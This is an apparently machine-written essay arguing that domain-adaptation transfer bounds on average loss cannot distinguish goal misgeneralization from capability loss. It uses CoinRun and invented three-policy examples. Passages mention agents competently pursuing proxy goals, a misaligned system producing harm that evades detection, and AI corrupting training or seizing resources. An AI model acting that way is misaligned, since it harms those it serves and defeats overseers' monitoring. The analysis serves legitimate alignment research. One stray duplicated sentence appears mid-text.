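# Why loss-based transfer bounds cannot distinguish goal misgeneralization from capability misgeneralization

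## What do transfer bounds promise, and in what two ways can a trained system fail?

A transfer bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on how many mistakes a trained system will make, on average, on data unlike its training data. For example, suppose a company trains a spam filter on mail from its current users and then installs it for a new user, whose mail looks different. A transfer bound would limit the share of the new user's messages that the filter will sort wrongly. These theorems come from domain adaptation, the branch of learning theory that deals with systems trained in one setting and used in another.

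A limit on the number of mistakes a system makes does not determine what kind of mistakes they are. The kind may hardly matter for a spam filter, but it matters more for a system that acts, such as a robot or a game-playing program, because such a system can fail in two different ways. It can lose its competence in the new setting and achieve nothing in particular, which researchers call *capability misgeneralization*. It can also stay competent but pursue the wrong goal, usually one that went together with the right goal throughout training. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*. A bound on average loss cannot distinguish the two failures because of what goes into such a bound.

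### Distributions, rules and losses

A distribution describes which situations come up and how often. A system trains on the *source distribution* and meets the *target distribution* afterwards. The best-known transfer bound comes from *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010). The paper covers questions with two possible answers, such as spam or not spam, and gives each distribution a labelling function, which provides the correct answer for every input.

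*An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) illustrates the remaining vocabulary with the example of predicting from a patient's cholesterol level whether the patient will develop heart disease. A simple rule outputs "disease" above some threshold and "healthy" below it. Each threshold gives a different rule, and a rule that turns inputs into answers is called a *hypothesis*. The set of rules the learner can choose from, here one for every possible threshold, is the *hypothesis class*. A neural network has a far larger hypothesis class, which contains every function that some setting of its weights would produce.

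Comparing rules requires a score for how wrong an answer is, called a loss. The simplest is the *0-1 loss*, which is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for an incorrect one. The *expected loss*, often called the risk, is the average loss over a whole distribution. With the 0-1 loss, it is the probability of a mistake and can be called the error.

When new examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, the theory offers a firm guarantee. In the simplest version that Kouw and Loog give, for a class with a finite number |H| of rules and a training set of n examples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

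true error − training error ≤ √[ (log |H| + log(2/δ)) / 2n ]

With 1,000 rules, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 0.023, so with 95% confidence the true error exceeds the training error by at most 2.3 percentage points. The proof relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample's average is likely to be from the average of the distribution it was drawn from. If the new examples come from a different distribution, the inequality no longer applies and the guarantee doesn't hold.

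### The bound and its proof

Ben-David and colleagues restore a guarantee by adding terms for the change of distribution. In their first bound, the main added term is the distance between the two distributions, measured on the set of inputs whose probability differs most between them. Nobody can estimate this distance reliably from a finite sample, and it is stricter than necessary because it counts differences on complicated sets of inputs that are irrelevant to any rule the learner might choose.

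The improved measure is called the *HΔH-divergence*. Any two rules from the hypothesis class disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. The divergence, d, is twice the largest gap between those two fractions over all pairs of rules. Two cholesterol thresholds disagree about exactly those patients whose levels lie between them, so d/2 is the largest difference between the shares of source and target patients in any one interval of cholesterol levels. If 30% of source patients and 45% of target patients fall in some interval, then d/2 is at least 0.15.

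Estimating d requires only inputs from the target, not correct answers. One trains a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, and the better it does, the larger the divergence. The result depends on the hypothesis class as well as the data. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) shows two overlapping samples that a linear classifier fails to separate but a nonlinear one separates fairly well. The divergence between them is therefore small for the linear class and large for the richer, nonlinear one.

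The last term in the bound accounts for the possibility that no single rule suits both settings. Let h* be the rule in the class with the smallest sum of source error and target error. Ben-David and colleagues call h* the ideal joint hypothesis and write λ for that sum. If cholesterol predicts disease in old patients but is irrelevant in young ones, every threshold will do badly in at least one group, and λ will be large.

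Writing εₛ(h) for the source error of a rule h and εₜ(h) for its target error, the bound is:

**εₜ(h) ≤ εₛ(h) + ½d + λ**

If a rule errs on 2% of source inputs, half the divergence is 10% and λ is 3%, then the rule errs on at most 15% of target inputs.

Let εₛ(h, h*) be the share of source inputs on which h and h* give different answers, and let εₜ(h, h*) be the corresponding share of target inputs. The proof is short and relies mainly on the triangle inequality, which here means that wherever h is wrong, either h* is wrong too or the two rules give different answers.

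1. On the target, therefore, εₜ(h) ≤ εₜ(h*) + εₜ(h, h*).
2. The two rules cannot disagree much more often on the target than on the source, because half the divergence caps the gap for every pair of rules: εₜ(h, h*) ≤ εₛ(h, h*) + ½d.
3. Wherever h and h* differ on a source input, at least one of them is wrong, so εₛ(h, h*) ≤ εₛ(h) + εₛ(h*).
4. Putting the pieces together gives εₜ(h) ≤ εₛ(h) + ½d + εₛ(h*) + εₜ(h*), and the last two terms are λ.

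The published theorem uses an estimate of d from unlabelled samples and adds a correction that shrinks as the samples grow. Redko and colleagues list about two dozen later results, which replace the divergence with other distances or the 0-1 loss with other losses. Most of them have the same basic form, a source error plus a term for the difference between the distributions.

The bound's usefulness depends heavily on λ. Computing λ requires labeled target data, and people usually want a transfer bound because they have too little of it. In practice, they assume that λ is small. Redko and colleagues point out that making source and target inputs look alike is not enough if no single rule has low error on both.

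The inequality also holds for every rule in the class at once, so it applies however the learner arrived at h and whichever features of the input h uses. Two rules with the same source error get the same upper bound, even if one uses the subject of an e-mail and the other uses the time of day it arrived.

### The same quantities for a system that acts

Unlike a classifier, which gives a single answer, a system that plays a game or steers a robot makes a long series of choices, each of which affects what it meets next. The theory of *reinforcement learning* (training by reward) has its own terms for this. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) sets out these terms for a system that faces many *levels*, or versions of the same kind of environment.

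A *policy*, written π, is a rule that maps what the system observes to what it does; it takes the place of the hypothesis. A *reward function*, R, assigns a number to each step, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues use "goal" as another word for it. The *return* of a policy is the total reward it collects, on average, with later rewards counting for a little less. If the reward at step t counts γᵗ times its face value, then

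V(π) = expected value of the sum over t of γᵗ × (reward at step t).

With γ = 0.999, a prize of 10 at step 100 adds about 9.05 to the return. A policy's *regret* is the best return any policy could achieve minus the return this policy gets. It is 0 for a perfect policy and larger for worse ones, so it serves as the expected loss.

The theorem of Ben-David and colleagues concerns classifiers and does not apply directly to regret, but regret has a simple transfer bound of its own. If rewards are scaled so that returns lie between 0 and 1, the regret on each level also lies in that range, and shifting a fraction p of the probability from some levels to others can raise average regret by at most p. Target regret is therefore at most source regret plus the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of levels. This bound has no λ because regret compares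 the policy's return on each level with the best possible return on that level.

### CoinRun

The clearest example of the two failures comes from CoinRun, a platform video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to a coin. A computer generates the levels, so a system can train on any number of them and then face new ones. According to OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, the company designed the game to measure how well trained systems perform on levels they have not seen, and placed a single coin at the end of each level.

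Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built an experiment around that last detail. They trained an agent (a system that acts) on 100,000 levels. The agent was a neural network that saw only the pixels on the screen. It started at the left and received a reward of 10 for touching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall, and touching it ended the episode. The agent learned to get there reliably. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random reachable place.

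The agent mostly ignored the coin it had trained to collect, often jumping straight past it. It still played skilfully after the change, dodging the enemies and clearing the obstacles on its way to the right-hand end of the level.

In the terms of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, touching the coin is the *intended goal*, R, the reward function the designers trained for. Getting to the right-hand end is a *proxy goal*, R′, a different reward function that favours the same behaviour as R in training but not everywhere else. The reward was for touching coins, as the designers wanted, and the agent scored badly on it in the test levels. This differs from *reward hacking*, where a system finds an unintended way to score well on a badly written reward.

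"Reach the end" is only a guess at the proxy goal. "Reach the wall" and "keep moving right" fit the training levels equally well, and Langosco and colleagues needed a further experiment, with a wall the agent could pass through, to choose between them. The exact wording matters little for the main finding, because under any of these descriptions the agent was capably pursuing something other than the coin.

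In slides on the same work, Langosco and colleagues give a contrasting example of capability misgeneralization in the same game. They changed the contrast of the agent's image input. The game and the coin were unchanged, but the agent could no longer make proper use of what it saw and failed to play competently.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) defines capability misgeneralization as a policy acting incompetently outside its training distribution, and goal misgeneralization as its behaviour there competently advancing some high-level goal other than the intended one. Both definitions depend on what counts as competent, which Langosco and colleagues try to specify with a formal test.

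The distinction matters in practice. Ngo and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that rates those results. Better predictions would probably reduce capability misgeneralization, but could worsen goal misgeneralization if the ratings are skewed, because the system would plan more skilfully towards the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues add that incompetence can only cause accidents, whereas a capable agent with a wrong goal can bring about arbitrarily bad situations.

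### Counting the failures

Langosco and colleagues also trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels that had the coin in a random place, to measure how this affected the failures. They counted a *capability failure* when the agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level, and *goal misgeneralization* when it missed the coin but reached the end.

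Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further. A network of the same design, trained with the same method, could evidently learn to go for the coin. Training on the original levels had not favored going for the coin over going to the right-hand end, because the coin was at that end in every level.

The researchers measured capability failures on training levels, where the coin was typically at the end, and goal misgeneralization on levels with a moved coin. The two rates therefore do not break down a single set of failures, and they do not show how often an agent lost its competence because the coin had moved. An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so the researchers also worked out how often an agent would collect an invisible coin. Even the agents that had never seen a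 moved coin in training missed it somewhat less often than that comparison predicts, so although they mostly ignored the coin, they apparently did not ignore it entirely.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the basic behaviour with a newly trained CoinRun agent. The paper tested the agent on 1,000 random versions of the test environment and again found that it ran past the coin to the right. In one set of trials, a more expert agent took over whenever the first agent was uncertain which action to take. This happened most often at the right-hand wall, where the coin should have been, and rarely when the agent came across the coin in the middle of a level.

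Trinh and colleagues suspect that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. If so, one could describe the agent either as wanting to reach the end of the level or as unable to recognize a coin, and it is not obvious that only one of these descriptions is right. I would still call its running and jumping competent, and so would most people who watch it play.

 Its running and jumping remain competent on either description.

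Langosco and colleagues could sort the failures only because they watched where each agent went and had a good idea of where a misdirected one would go. They could not have sorted them from the reward. An agent that collides with a monster just after the start collects 0, and so does an agent that clears every obstacle, passes the coin and waits at the far wall until time runs out. On the same level, the two have exactly the same regret and add the same amount to the average that a transfer bound limits. The remaining question is whether any bound on that average, however tight, could show which goal a system is pursuing, or whether it is pursuing one at all.

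## Why does a bound on expected loss not show which goal a system pursues?

Even a perfectly tight bound on average loss cannot show whether a system is pursuing the wrong goal or has lost its competence. A small invented example, based closely on the CoinRun experiment of Langosco and colleagues, shows this with numbers. The calculations are original but rely on existing theorems.

### A hundred levels and three policies

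In every training level, the coin lies at the right-hand end. The system then faces 100 test levels. Forty look just like the training levels. In the other 60, the coin lies somewhere else and the background never appeared in training. To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat each run through a level as a single choice of destination. The loss is 0 if the system ends up at the coin and 1 otherwise.

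We compare three policies. The *intended policy* always goes to the coin. The *proxy policy* always goes to the right-hand end. The *broken policy* goes to the coin in the 40 familiar levels. In the other 60, its image processing fails on the new background, and it stalls at the start.

In training, all three policies reach the coin every time, so each has a source error of 0. In the test levels, the intended policy still makes no mistakes. The proxy and broken policies are each wrong in 60 levels out of 100, so both have a target error of 0.6, even though anyone watching the screen could tell those two apart.

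The example needs at least three destinations so that two rules can be wrong in different ways. In a yes-or-no problem such as spam filtering, two rules that are both wrong about a message must give the same answer. The theorem of Ben-David and colleagues covers only yes-or-no problems, but its proof works for any number of possible answers. Redko and colleagues describe a later version of the theory, by Mansour and others, that allows any bounded, symmetric loss obeying the triangle inequality. The loss used here meets those conditions. Half the divergence is still the largest gap, over all pairs of rules, between how often the two rules disagree on the target and how often they disagree on the source.

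### What the bound gives for each policy

Let the hypothesis class consist of just these three policies. On the source they never disagree. In each of the 60 changed levels they choose three different destinations, so every pair disagrees on 0.6 of the target. Half the divergence is therefore 0.6. The joint error λ is 0, because the intended policy makes no mistakes in either setting. For each faulty policy the bound is

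target error ≤ 0 + 0.6 + 0 = 0.6,

which is exactly its true target error.

The bound is 0.6 for both faulty policies and cannot be lowered for either. Looseness, a common complaint about bounds in learning theory and a fair one for large neural networks, is therefore not the problem here. The intended policy also has a bound of 0.6, although its actual target error is 0.

Removing policies from the class shows what the two added terms measure.

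| Hypothesis class | Half the divergence | λ | Bound on target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three policies | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Intended and proxy | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Intended and broken | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Proxy and broken | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Intended only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bound stays the same if we remove only the broken policy or only the proxy policy. The divergence is 0.6 whenever the class contains two policies that agree on the source and differ in the 60 changed levels, whether they differ because one has a different goal or because one has stopped working. Removing only the intended policy raises the smallest combined error, λ, to 0.6 and the bound to 1.2, which is useless as a limit on a probability. A large λ therefore means that no policy in the class does well in both settings, but we can't determine from it what is wrong with the policies.

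The divergence does not depend on the intended goal, because it compares the policies' choices with one another, not with the correct answer. If the designers had wanted the character to reach the right-hand end, the divergence would still be 0.6, λ would still be 0 (now because of the proxy policy), and the bound would be the same for all three policies.

Newer bounds have the same limitation. Wang and Mao (2024), in *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation*, derive several that add a source error, a measure of discrepancy and a joint error. Their discrepancy belongs to a particular rule h, because it compares h with every other rule in the class instead of comparing all possible pairs. One might hope that this would separate the proxy policy from the broken one. In one version, which uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, the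 discrepancy is the largest value over all other rules h′ of

| average source disagreement − log(average over the target of e^disagreement) |,

where the disagreement in a level is 1 if h and h′ choose different destinations and 0 if they choose the same one. For the proxy policy this comes to log(0.4 + 0.6e), or about 0.71. For the broken policy it comes to the same number, since each policy differs from the others in the same 60 levels.

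### Scoring by a second goal

The two faulty policies do get different scores if we measure them against a different goal. As before, R is "reach the coin" and R′ is "reach the right-hand end".

| Policy | Source error by R | Target error by R | Source error by R′ | Target error by R′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Proxy | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Broken | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

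Measured by R′, the proxy policy is perfect, while the broken policy still fails in 60 levels. This fits the ordinary reason for calling the proxy policy competent, which is that it reliably achieves something. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) includes a similar comparison in its definition of goal misgeneralization, which requires an agent to do badly by the training goal on new distributions while acting optimally by some other goal.

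A second transfer bound, computed under R′, would not distinguish the policies as the measured errors do. All three policies have a source error of 0 under R′, half the divergence is still 0.6, and λ is still 0. The bound on target error under R′ is therefore 0.6 for both the proxy policy and the broken one, even though the proxy policy's actual error is 0. The two goals agree on every source level, so the source errors contain no information about which goal a policy follows, and no other term in the bound varies between policies.

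Whether a policy looks competent also depends on which second goal it is judged against. The broken policy is perfect if the goal is "go to the coin on familiar backgrounds and stay put on all others". Most people would reject this as a goal, but the policy's errors don't rule it out. Whether behaviour alone can reveal the right second goal is a separate problem.

In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) point out that an ordinary guarantee in learning theory concerns the expected value of one fixed loss on one fixed distribution, and does not establish that a system with a low expected loss achieves what its designers wanted. Their proposal extends the idea of multiple scores to a large collection of requirements, each with its own loss, distribution of situations and threshold for acceptable loss. The aim is to minimize the probability that a system violates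 a requirement drawn at random.

Using many losses could help on the 60 changed levels, but only if one keeps the results separate. Suppose the policy is required to reach the coin and to get away from the start. The proxy policy violates only the first requirement, and the broken policy violates both. Now add a third requirement, never to run past a coin without taking it. The proxy policy violates this too, but the broken policy satisfies it by standing still, so each policy violates two requirements out of three. The list of violations still distinguishes the policies, but the overall share of violations, which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose to minimize, is the same for both.

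### Policies with the same losses

The example is a case of a more general argument, which is also a short original derivation. Let ℓ(π, x) be the loss of policy π in level x, measured by the intended goal. Let T be any statistic computed only from these losses, such as their average, their variance, the worst case, or an upper bound on any of these.

1. If two policies have the same loss in every level, T has the same value for both.
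2. The proxy policy and the broken policy have the same loss in every level: 0 throughout training, 0 in the 40 familiar test levels and 1 in the 60 changed ones.
3. A procedure that receives only T and has to answer "wrong goal" or "lost competence" therefore gives the same answer for both policies, and is wrong about one of them.

Testing on more levels of the same two kinds would not help, because the losses would match on those too. If T is only an average, the losses don't even have to match on each level. A policy that runs to the right-hand end in 30 of the changed levels and stalls in the other 30 also has a target error of 0.6.

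An average can hide many other kinds of differences. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe two self-driving models that learn to imitate human drivers. Model A predicts routine driving on wide roads slightly better than model B, but handles rare hazards much worse. As an invented example, suppose that hazards make up 1% of situations. Model A has a loss of 0.10 on routine stretches and 0.90 in hazards, while model B has a loss of 0.12 on routine stretches and 0.10 in hazards. A's average loss is then 0.108 and B's is about 0.120, so A looks better even though it is far more dangerous.

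The argument has an exception when the loss assigns different values to different failures. If the loss were 0.5 for stalling and 1 for reaching the wrong place, the proxy policy would average 0.6 and the broken policy 0.3. The average would still be ambiguous, since a policy that ran to the wrong end in 30 of the changed levels and found the coin in the other 30 would also average 0.3. The losses on individual levels would show which failure occurred, because only a stall gives a loss of 0.5. But this works only because the designers decided in advance which outcomes count as incompetence and wrote that decision into the loss.

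A further objection is that real failures of the two kinds often have quite different scores. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, an expert bot visits them correctly and the agent learns to follow it. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that always uses a wrong order, the agent kept following, navigating the obstacles well and collecting one penalty after another. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. Following the wrong bot earned a heavily negative total, whereas doing nothing or acting at random would usually earn 0 or 1.

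A very bad score can be some evidence that an agent is competently pursuing the wrong goal, because an agent moving at random would rarely score so badly. This inference requires knowing what incompetent agents typically score in that game, which the loss alone does not show. The inference also fails in games like CoinRun, where the return cannot fall below 0 and an agent that does nothing gets the worst possible score. An upper bound on the loss does not help in either case, because the system's actual loss may be far below the bound.

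The argument also applies only to the levels used to compute the statistic. In the 60 changed levels, the coin's position and the background change together. On new levels with a moved coin and the old background, the broken policy would collect the coin and the proxy policy would run past it, so their losses would differ. But someone would have to build those levels and run the policies on them to find this difference, because a transfer bound for the original test levels would not reveal it.

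### Why many behaviours have the same return

For a system that acts over many steps, there is a standard way to see how much information a single number loses. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a policy by its *occupancy measure*, written η, which lists how often the policy takes each action in each state. Later visits count for less, as later rewards do:

η(s, a) = sum over t of γᵗ × (probability of being in state s and taking action a at step t).

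If R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, the return is a weighted sum:

V(π) = sum over all s and a of η(s, a) × R(s, a).

The occupancy measure describes behaviour almost completely, because one can recover the policy from it in every state the policy visits. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the occupancy measure splits the calculation of return into two steps. The first step maps the policy to its occupancy measure without using the reward. The second is a linear map from the occupancy measure to the return, which reduces a long list of frequencies to one number.

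In the hundred-level example, a run can end in four ways, so the list of frequencies has four entries. The table ignores discounting and gives a reward of 10 for success under either goal.

| Where the run ends | Intended | Proxy | Broken | Reward by R | Reward by R′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-hand end, with the coin there | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 10 | 10 |
| At a coin elsewhere | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
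| Right-hand end, with no coin | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Return by R | 10 | 4 | 4 | | |
| Return by R′ | 4 | 10 | 4 | | |

The proxy policy differs from the broken one only in the third and fourth rows, and R gives both rows a reward of 0. Two policies have the same return if they differ only in unrewarded outcomes, or if the gains and losses from their differences cancel.

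Such coincidences are normal, as a short dimension count (not taken from either paper) shows. In a game with S states, all of them reachable, and A actions in each, the possible occupancy measures fill a region with S × (A − 1) dimensions. Fixing the return adds one linear equation, which removes at most one dimension. With 10 states and 4 actions there are 30 dimensions, and fixing the return leaves at least 29 unless the return is the highest or lowest possible. CoinRun has far more states. A perfect return is more informative, because there may be only one policy that achieves it, but a system that has failed on the target distribution does not have a perfect return there.

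Scoring the policies by another goal can remove another dimension. With 30 suitably different goals, we could work out the whole occupancy measure of the small game. That would be a full record of what the system does, which is much more than a transfer bound provides.

### A good rule may exist without training finding it

Redko and colleagues describe λ as a measure of the capacity to adapt, but that capacity belongs to the whole hypothesis class. λ depends only on the best rule in the class, not on the rule that training picks, so λ = 0 does not show that training picked a good rule.

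In the hundred-level example, λ is 0 only because the class contains the intended policy. It would still be 0 if training produced the proxy policy every time. Training on the source rewards low source error, and all three policies have the lowest possible source error. If training chose among them at random, it would produce a faulty policy two times out of three.

In practice, which goal a system pursues depends mostly on factors outside the bound. Shah and colleagues attribute it to a network's inductive biases (its built-in tendency to learn some rules more readily than others) and to chance effects such as the random starting weights. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that many settings of a network's weights can achieve the same training loss but solve the problem in different ways, with different results outside the training distribution.

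They also describe a theoretical reason why the wrong rule might win. In Bayesian inference, which gives each candidate solution a probability based on the data, the log-probability of a solution after n examples is roughly

−(n × loss + c × log n) + a constant,

where c measures the solution's complexity. If two solutions have the same training loss, the simpler one is more probable, and further examples of the same kind increase its lead. It can even win with a somewhat worse loss. Suppose that the simpler solution's loss is higher by 0.001 and its complexity is lower by 5. It stays ahead as long as 0.001 × n is less than 5 × log n, which is true up to about 54,500 examples. (These numbers are again invented.) If "go right" is simpler for a network than "find the coin", a large training set with every coin at the right-hand end would favour the proxy policy. Langosco and colleagues likewise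 expect networks to learn proxies that are easier than the intended goal. The formula applies to an idealized form of inference, though, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training does not necessarily find the most probable solution.

Friedl and colleagues prove a related result without assuming anything about simplicity. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both goals have the same optimal policies on every training distribution. In one of their examples, a system learns to judge whether computer code is correct from a human engineer's labels, which are always right. Predicting whether the code is correct and predicting what the engineer would say work equally well in training but give different answers on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. Suppose a training method may produce any agent that is optimal in training,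 and the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and one that leads to much worse results elsewhere. They show that the method may then produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal on new distributions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that are only close to optimal in training.

These results show what can happen but do not give its probability. The training levels in the hundred-level example are ambiguous in this sense because going to the coin and going to the right-hand end are the same there. A method that can produce any policy that is optimal in training can produce either the proxy policy or the broken policy, since both are optimal in every training level.

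## Does a small enough bound make the distinction unnecessary?

A defender of loss bounds can concede that a bound never shows why a system fails, but argue that the cause hardly matters if failures are rare enough. Suppose a theorem guaranteed that a system's expected loss was at most 0.001, using the right loss and the distribution the system will actually face. In the hundred-level example, this would rule out both the proxy policy and the broken policy, since each has an expected loss of 0.6, so we would not need to tell them apart.

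The reply works for proxy goals in general. A situation is *distinguishing* if pursuing the proxy goal there gives a clearly worse result by the intended goal. If such situations make up a fraction q of the target distribution and the loss from pursuing the proxy goal is at least c in each, a system that pursues it has an expected loss of at least q × c. If expected loss is limited to 0.001, q is at most 0.001/c. With c = 1, a system with the wrong goal can meet the limit only if no more than one situation in a thousand is distinguishing. The same arithmetic limits how often a system can lose its competence.

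Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, describes the conditions that favour this defence in *Low stakes alignment*. A setting is low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behaviour over long periods matters. The developers keep retraining the system on the situations that come up. When those situations change, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it. Retraining would work for either failure. Levels with a moved coin would teach an agent to look for the coin, and levels with new backgrounds would teach it to cope with them.

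Christiano also states the aim formally. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can change the total value achieved, k the number of decisions before new data affects the system, and T the total number of decisions. The system's total value should fall short of an aligned system's by at most roughly ρ × k × √T, or ρ × k / √T per decision. With ρ = 1 and k = 100, ignoring constant factors, the bound is 0.1 per decision over a million decisions and 0.01 over 100 million.

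For standard training methods, mathematicians have proved guarantees of this kind only for convex losses, which have no false minima where training can get stuck. Neural networks do not have convex losses, though Christiano expects them to behave similarly in practice. The argument also assumes that the training objective measures the right thing and that no AI system can corrupt the training or seize resources before the next round of retraining. Within those limits, I think the defence succeeds. It covers the spam filter and probably most uses of machine learning where people can easily undo mistakes.

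### Rare failures can be severe

The 0-1 loss gives every failure the same score. Suppose a robot does 1 unit of harm when it stalls and 10,000 units when it competently carries out the wrong task. An expected loss of 0.001 allows about 1,000 failures in a million decisions, and the total harm is 1,000 units if they are all stalls but 10 million if they are all wrong tasks. Capability failures can be severe too, since a car that stops recognizing pedestrians can kill people. In either case, a bound on the 0-1 loss doesn't show how severe the failures are.

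The obvious fix, making the loss proportional to the harm so that it runs from 0 to 10,000, makes a small bound much harder to get. In the simple transfer bound for regret, the term for the change of distribution becomes 10,000 times as large. To keep that term below 0.001, the source and target distributions would have to agree on the probability of every set of situations to within one in ten million. Few real pairs of distributions are that close, and nobody could confirm it from a realistic number of samples. If the harm has no upper limit, this method gives no bound.

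Direct testing has a similar problem. If a system passes all of 3,000 independent tests drawn from the target distribution, we can be 95% confident that it fails at most about once in a thousand times. But the testers have seen no failures, so they have learned little about how bad one would be.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates, for each query in a test set, how likely a language model is to respond with a specified harmful behaviour. It then extrapolates how the highest of these probabilities grow as the number of queries increases. Its forecasts of misuse risk at 90,000 queries, made from only 900, were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. The method can therefore give useful warning of a failure that never occurred in testing.

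The forecast depends, however, on common inputs giving some hint of what happens on rare ones. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that without such a hint, no forecaster who sees only common inputs can predict the rare scores. If the test set lacks some rare kind of input, the forecast will tend to be too low. The proxy policy is an extreme case. It reaches the coin every time the coin is at the right-hand end, so a million such levels would not produce even a near miss. The broken policy is just as hard to forecast, because its image processing works perfectly until the background changes. A more gradual loss of competence would probably give more warning.

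Language models can also fail rarely because they generate outputs partly at random, so a prompt that produced a harmless answer in testing may produce a harmful one later. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) finds that harmful outputs which are rare for a supposedly safe model would still occur at the scale of real use. The paper estimates their probability efficiently using a deliberately unsafe version of the model, and another language model classifies outputs as harmful or not. It acknowledges that a sufficiently strong misaligned system could produce harmful behaviour that escapes detection. The cause of the failure therefore affects the measurement, because a system that has merely lost its competence is much less likely to hide its mistakes.

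### Negative rewards separate only some cases

A reward that can fall below zero reflects severity better than a 0-1 loss, and it sometimes gives a clue to the cause. The sphere-visiting agent of Shah and colleagues scored far below zero when it followed the wrong bot, but only got stuck when its view was turned upside down. These results came from two different changes to the environment, so they do not show that the score would separate the two failures if both could occur in the same test.

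We can check this by adding a hazard to the hundred-level example. The coin is worth 1, stalling is worth 0, and the 60 changed levels now have a hazard worth −1 at the right-hand end. We also add a second broken policy, which cannot interpret the new background and runs into the hazard by accident.

| Policy | Reward in the 40 familiar levels | Reward in the 60 changed levels | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
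| Intended | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Proxy | 1 | −1 | −0.2 |
| Broken, stalls | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Broken, blunders into the hazard | 1 | −1 | −0.2 |

The new reward separates the proxy policy from the original broken policy but not from the new one. The result also depends on where the designers put the hazard. If they had put it at the start of the changed levels, the stalling policy would score −0.2 and the proxy policy 0.4.

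A low score can still count as evidence. Suppose that, in similar systems, 80% of wrong goals and 5% of competence failures led to scores this low, and that competence failures were four times as common as wrong goals. The odds after seeing the score would be 0.8 × 1 to 0.05 × 4, or 4 to 1 in favour of a wrong goal. But getting those percentages would require studying many failed systems and diagnosing each by other means.

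### A system can change the situations it meets

The defence assumes a bound for the distribution the system will meet, but that distribution may depend on what the system does. Shah and colleagues demonstrate this with Tree Gridworld, an environment where an agent earns reward by chopping down trees. Trees grow back faster when more of them are left, so the best policy is to chop sparingly when they are scarce. While the agent is unskilled, trees remain plentiful and faster chopping earns more. Once it becomes skilled, it changes its own environment by cutting down all the trees, and then earns almost nothing for a long time before it learns to chop sustainably.

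Suppose, for example, that chopping as fast as possible has a loss of 0 when trees are plentiful and 1 when they are scarce. While the agent is clumsy, trees are scarce 1% of the time, so fast chopping has an expected loss of 0.01 on that distribution. If a skilled agent that chops this way makes trees scarce 90% of the time, its expected loss rises to 0.9. A transfer bound is still valid, because the two distributions differ by 0.89 and 0.01 + 0.89 = 0.9. But calculating the 0.89 in advance would require knowing how often the skilled agent would make trees scarce.

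The study of *performative prediction* deals with models that change the data they meet. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, give the example of a navigation system that recommends the fastest road to so many drivers that the road becomes congested. They write D(θ) for the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. The relevant average is then the *performative risk*:

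PR(θ) = expected loss of model θ on the distribution D(θ).

A low loss on the distribution produced by an earlier model does not guarantee a low performative risk.

Retraining can help in this setting too. If the loss and the distribution's response to the model are well behaved enough, repeated retraining reaches a *stable* model, which is the best one for the distribution it produces. Kehrenberg and colleagues stress that a stable model is not necessarily optimal, because a different model might produce a distribution on which it does better. Their basic setup also assumes that the distribution depends only on the current model, not on earlier ones. This assumption fails in Tree Gridworld, where an agent that has learned to chop sustainably still has to wait for the trees to grow back. No single chop matters much there, but many chops happen before the agent corrects its behaviour, so in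 Christiano's notation ρ is small but ρ × k is large.

Incompetence can cause the same problem without any wrong goal. In *imitation learning*, a policy learns to copy recordings of an expert. Small errors take it into states that the expert never visited, where it may make larger errors. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies this in systems with continuous actions, such as robots. It constructs problems in which disturbances die away quickly on their own and the expert is smooth and deterministic. If the imitator is also smooth and deterministic, its error when it runs can still exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. In a made-up example, an error of 0.0001 that grows by 10% a step reaches about 1.4 after 100 steps.

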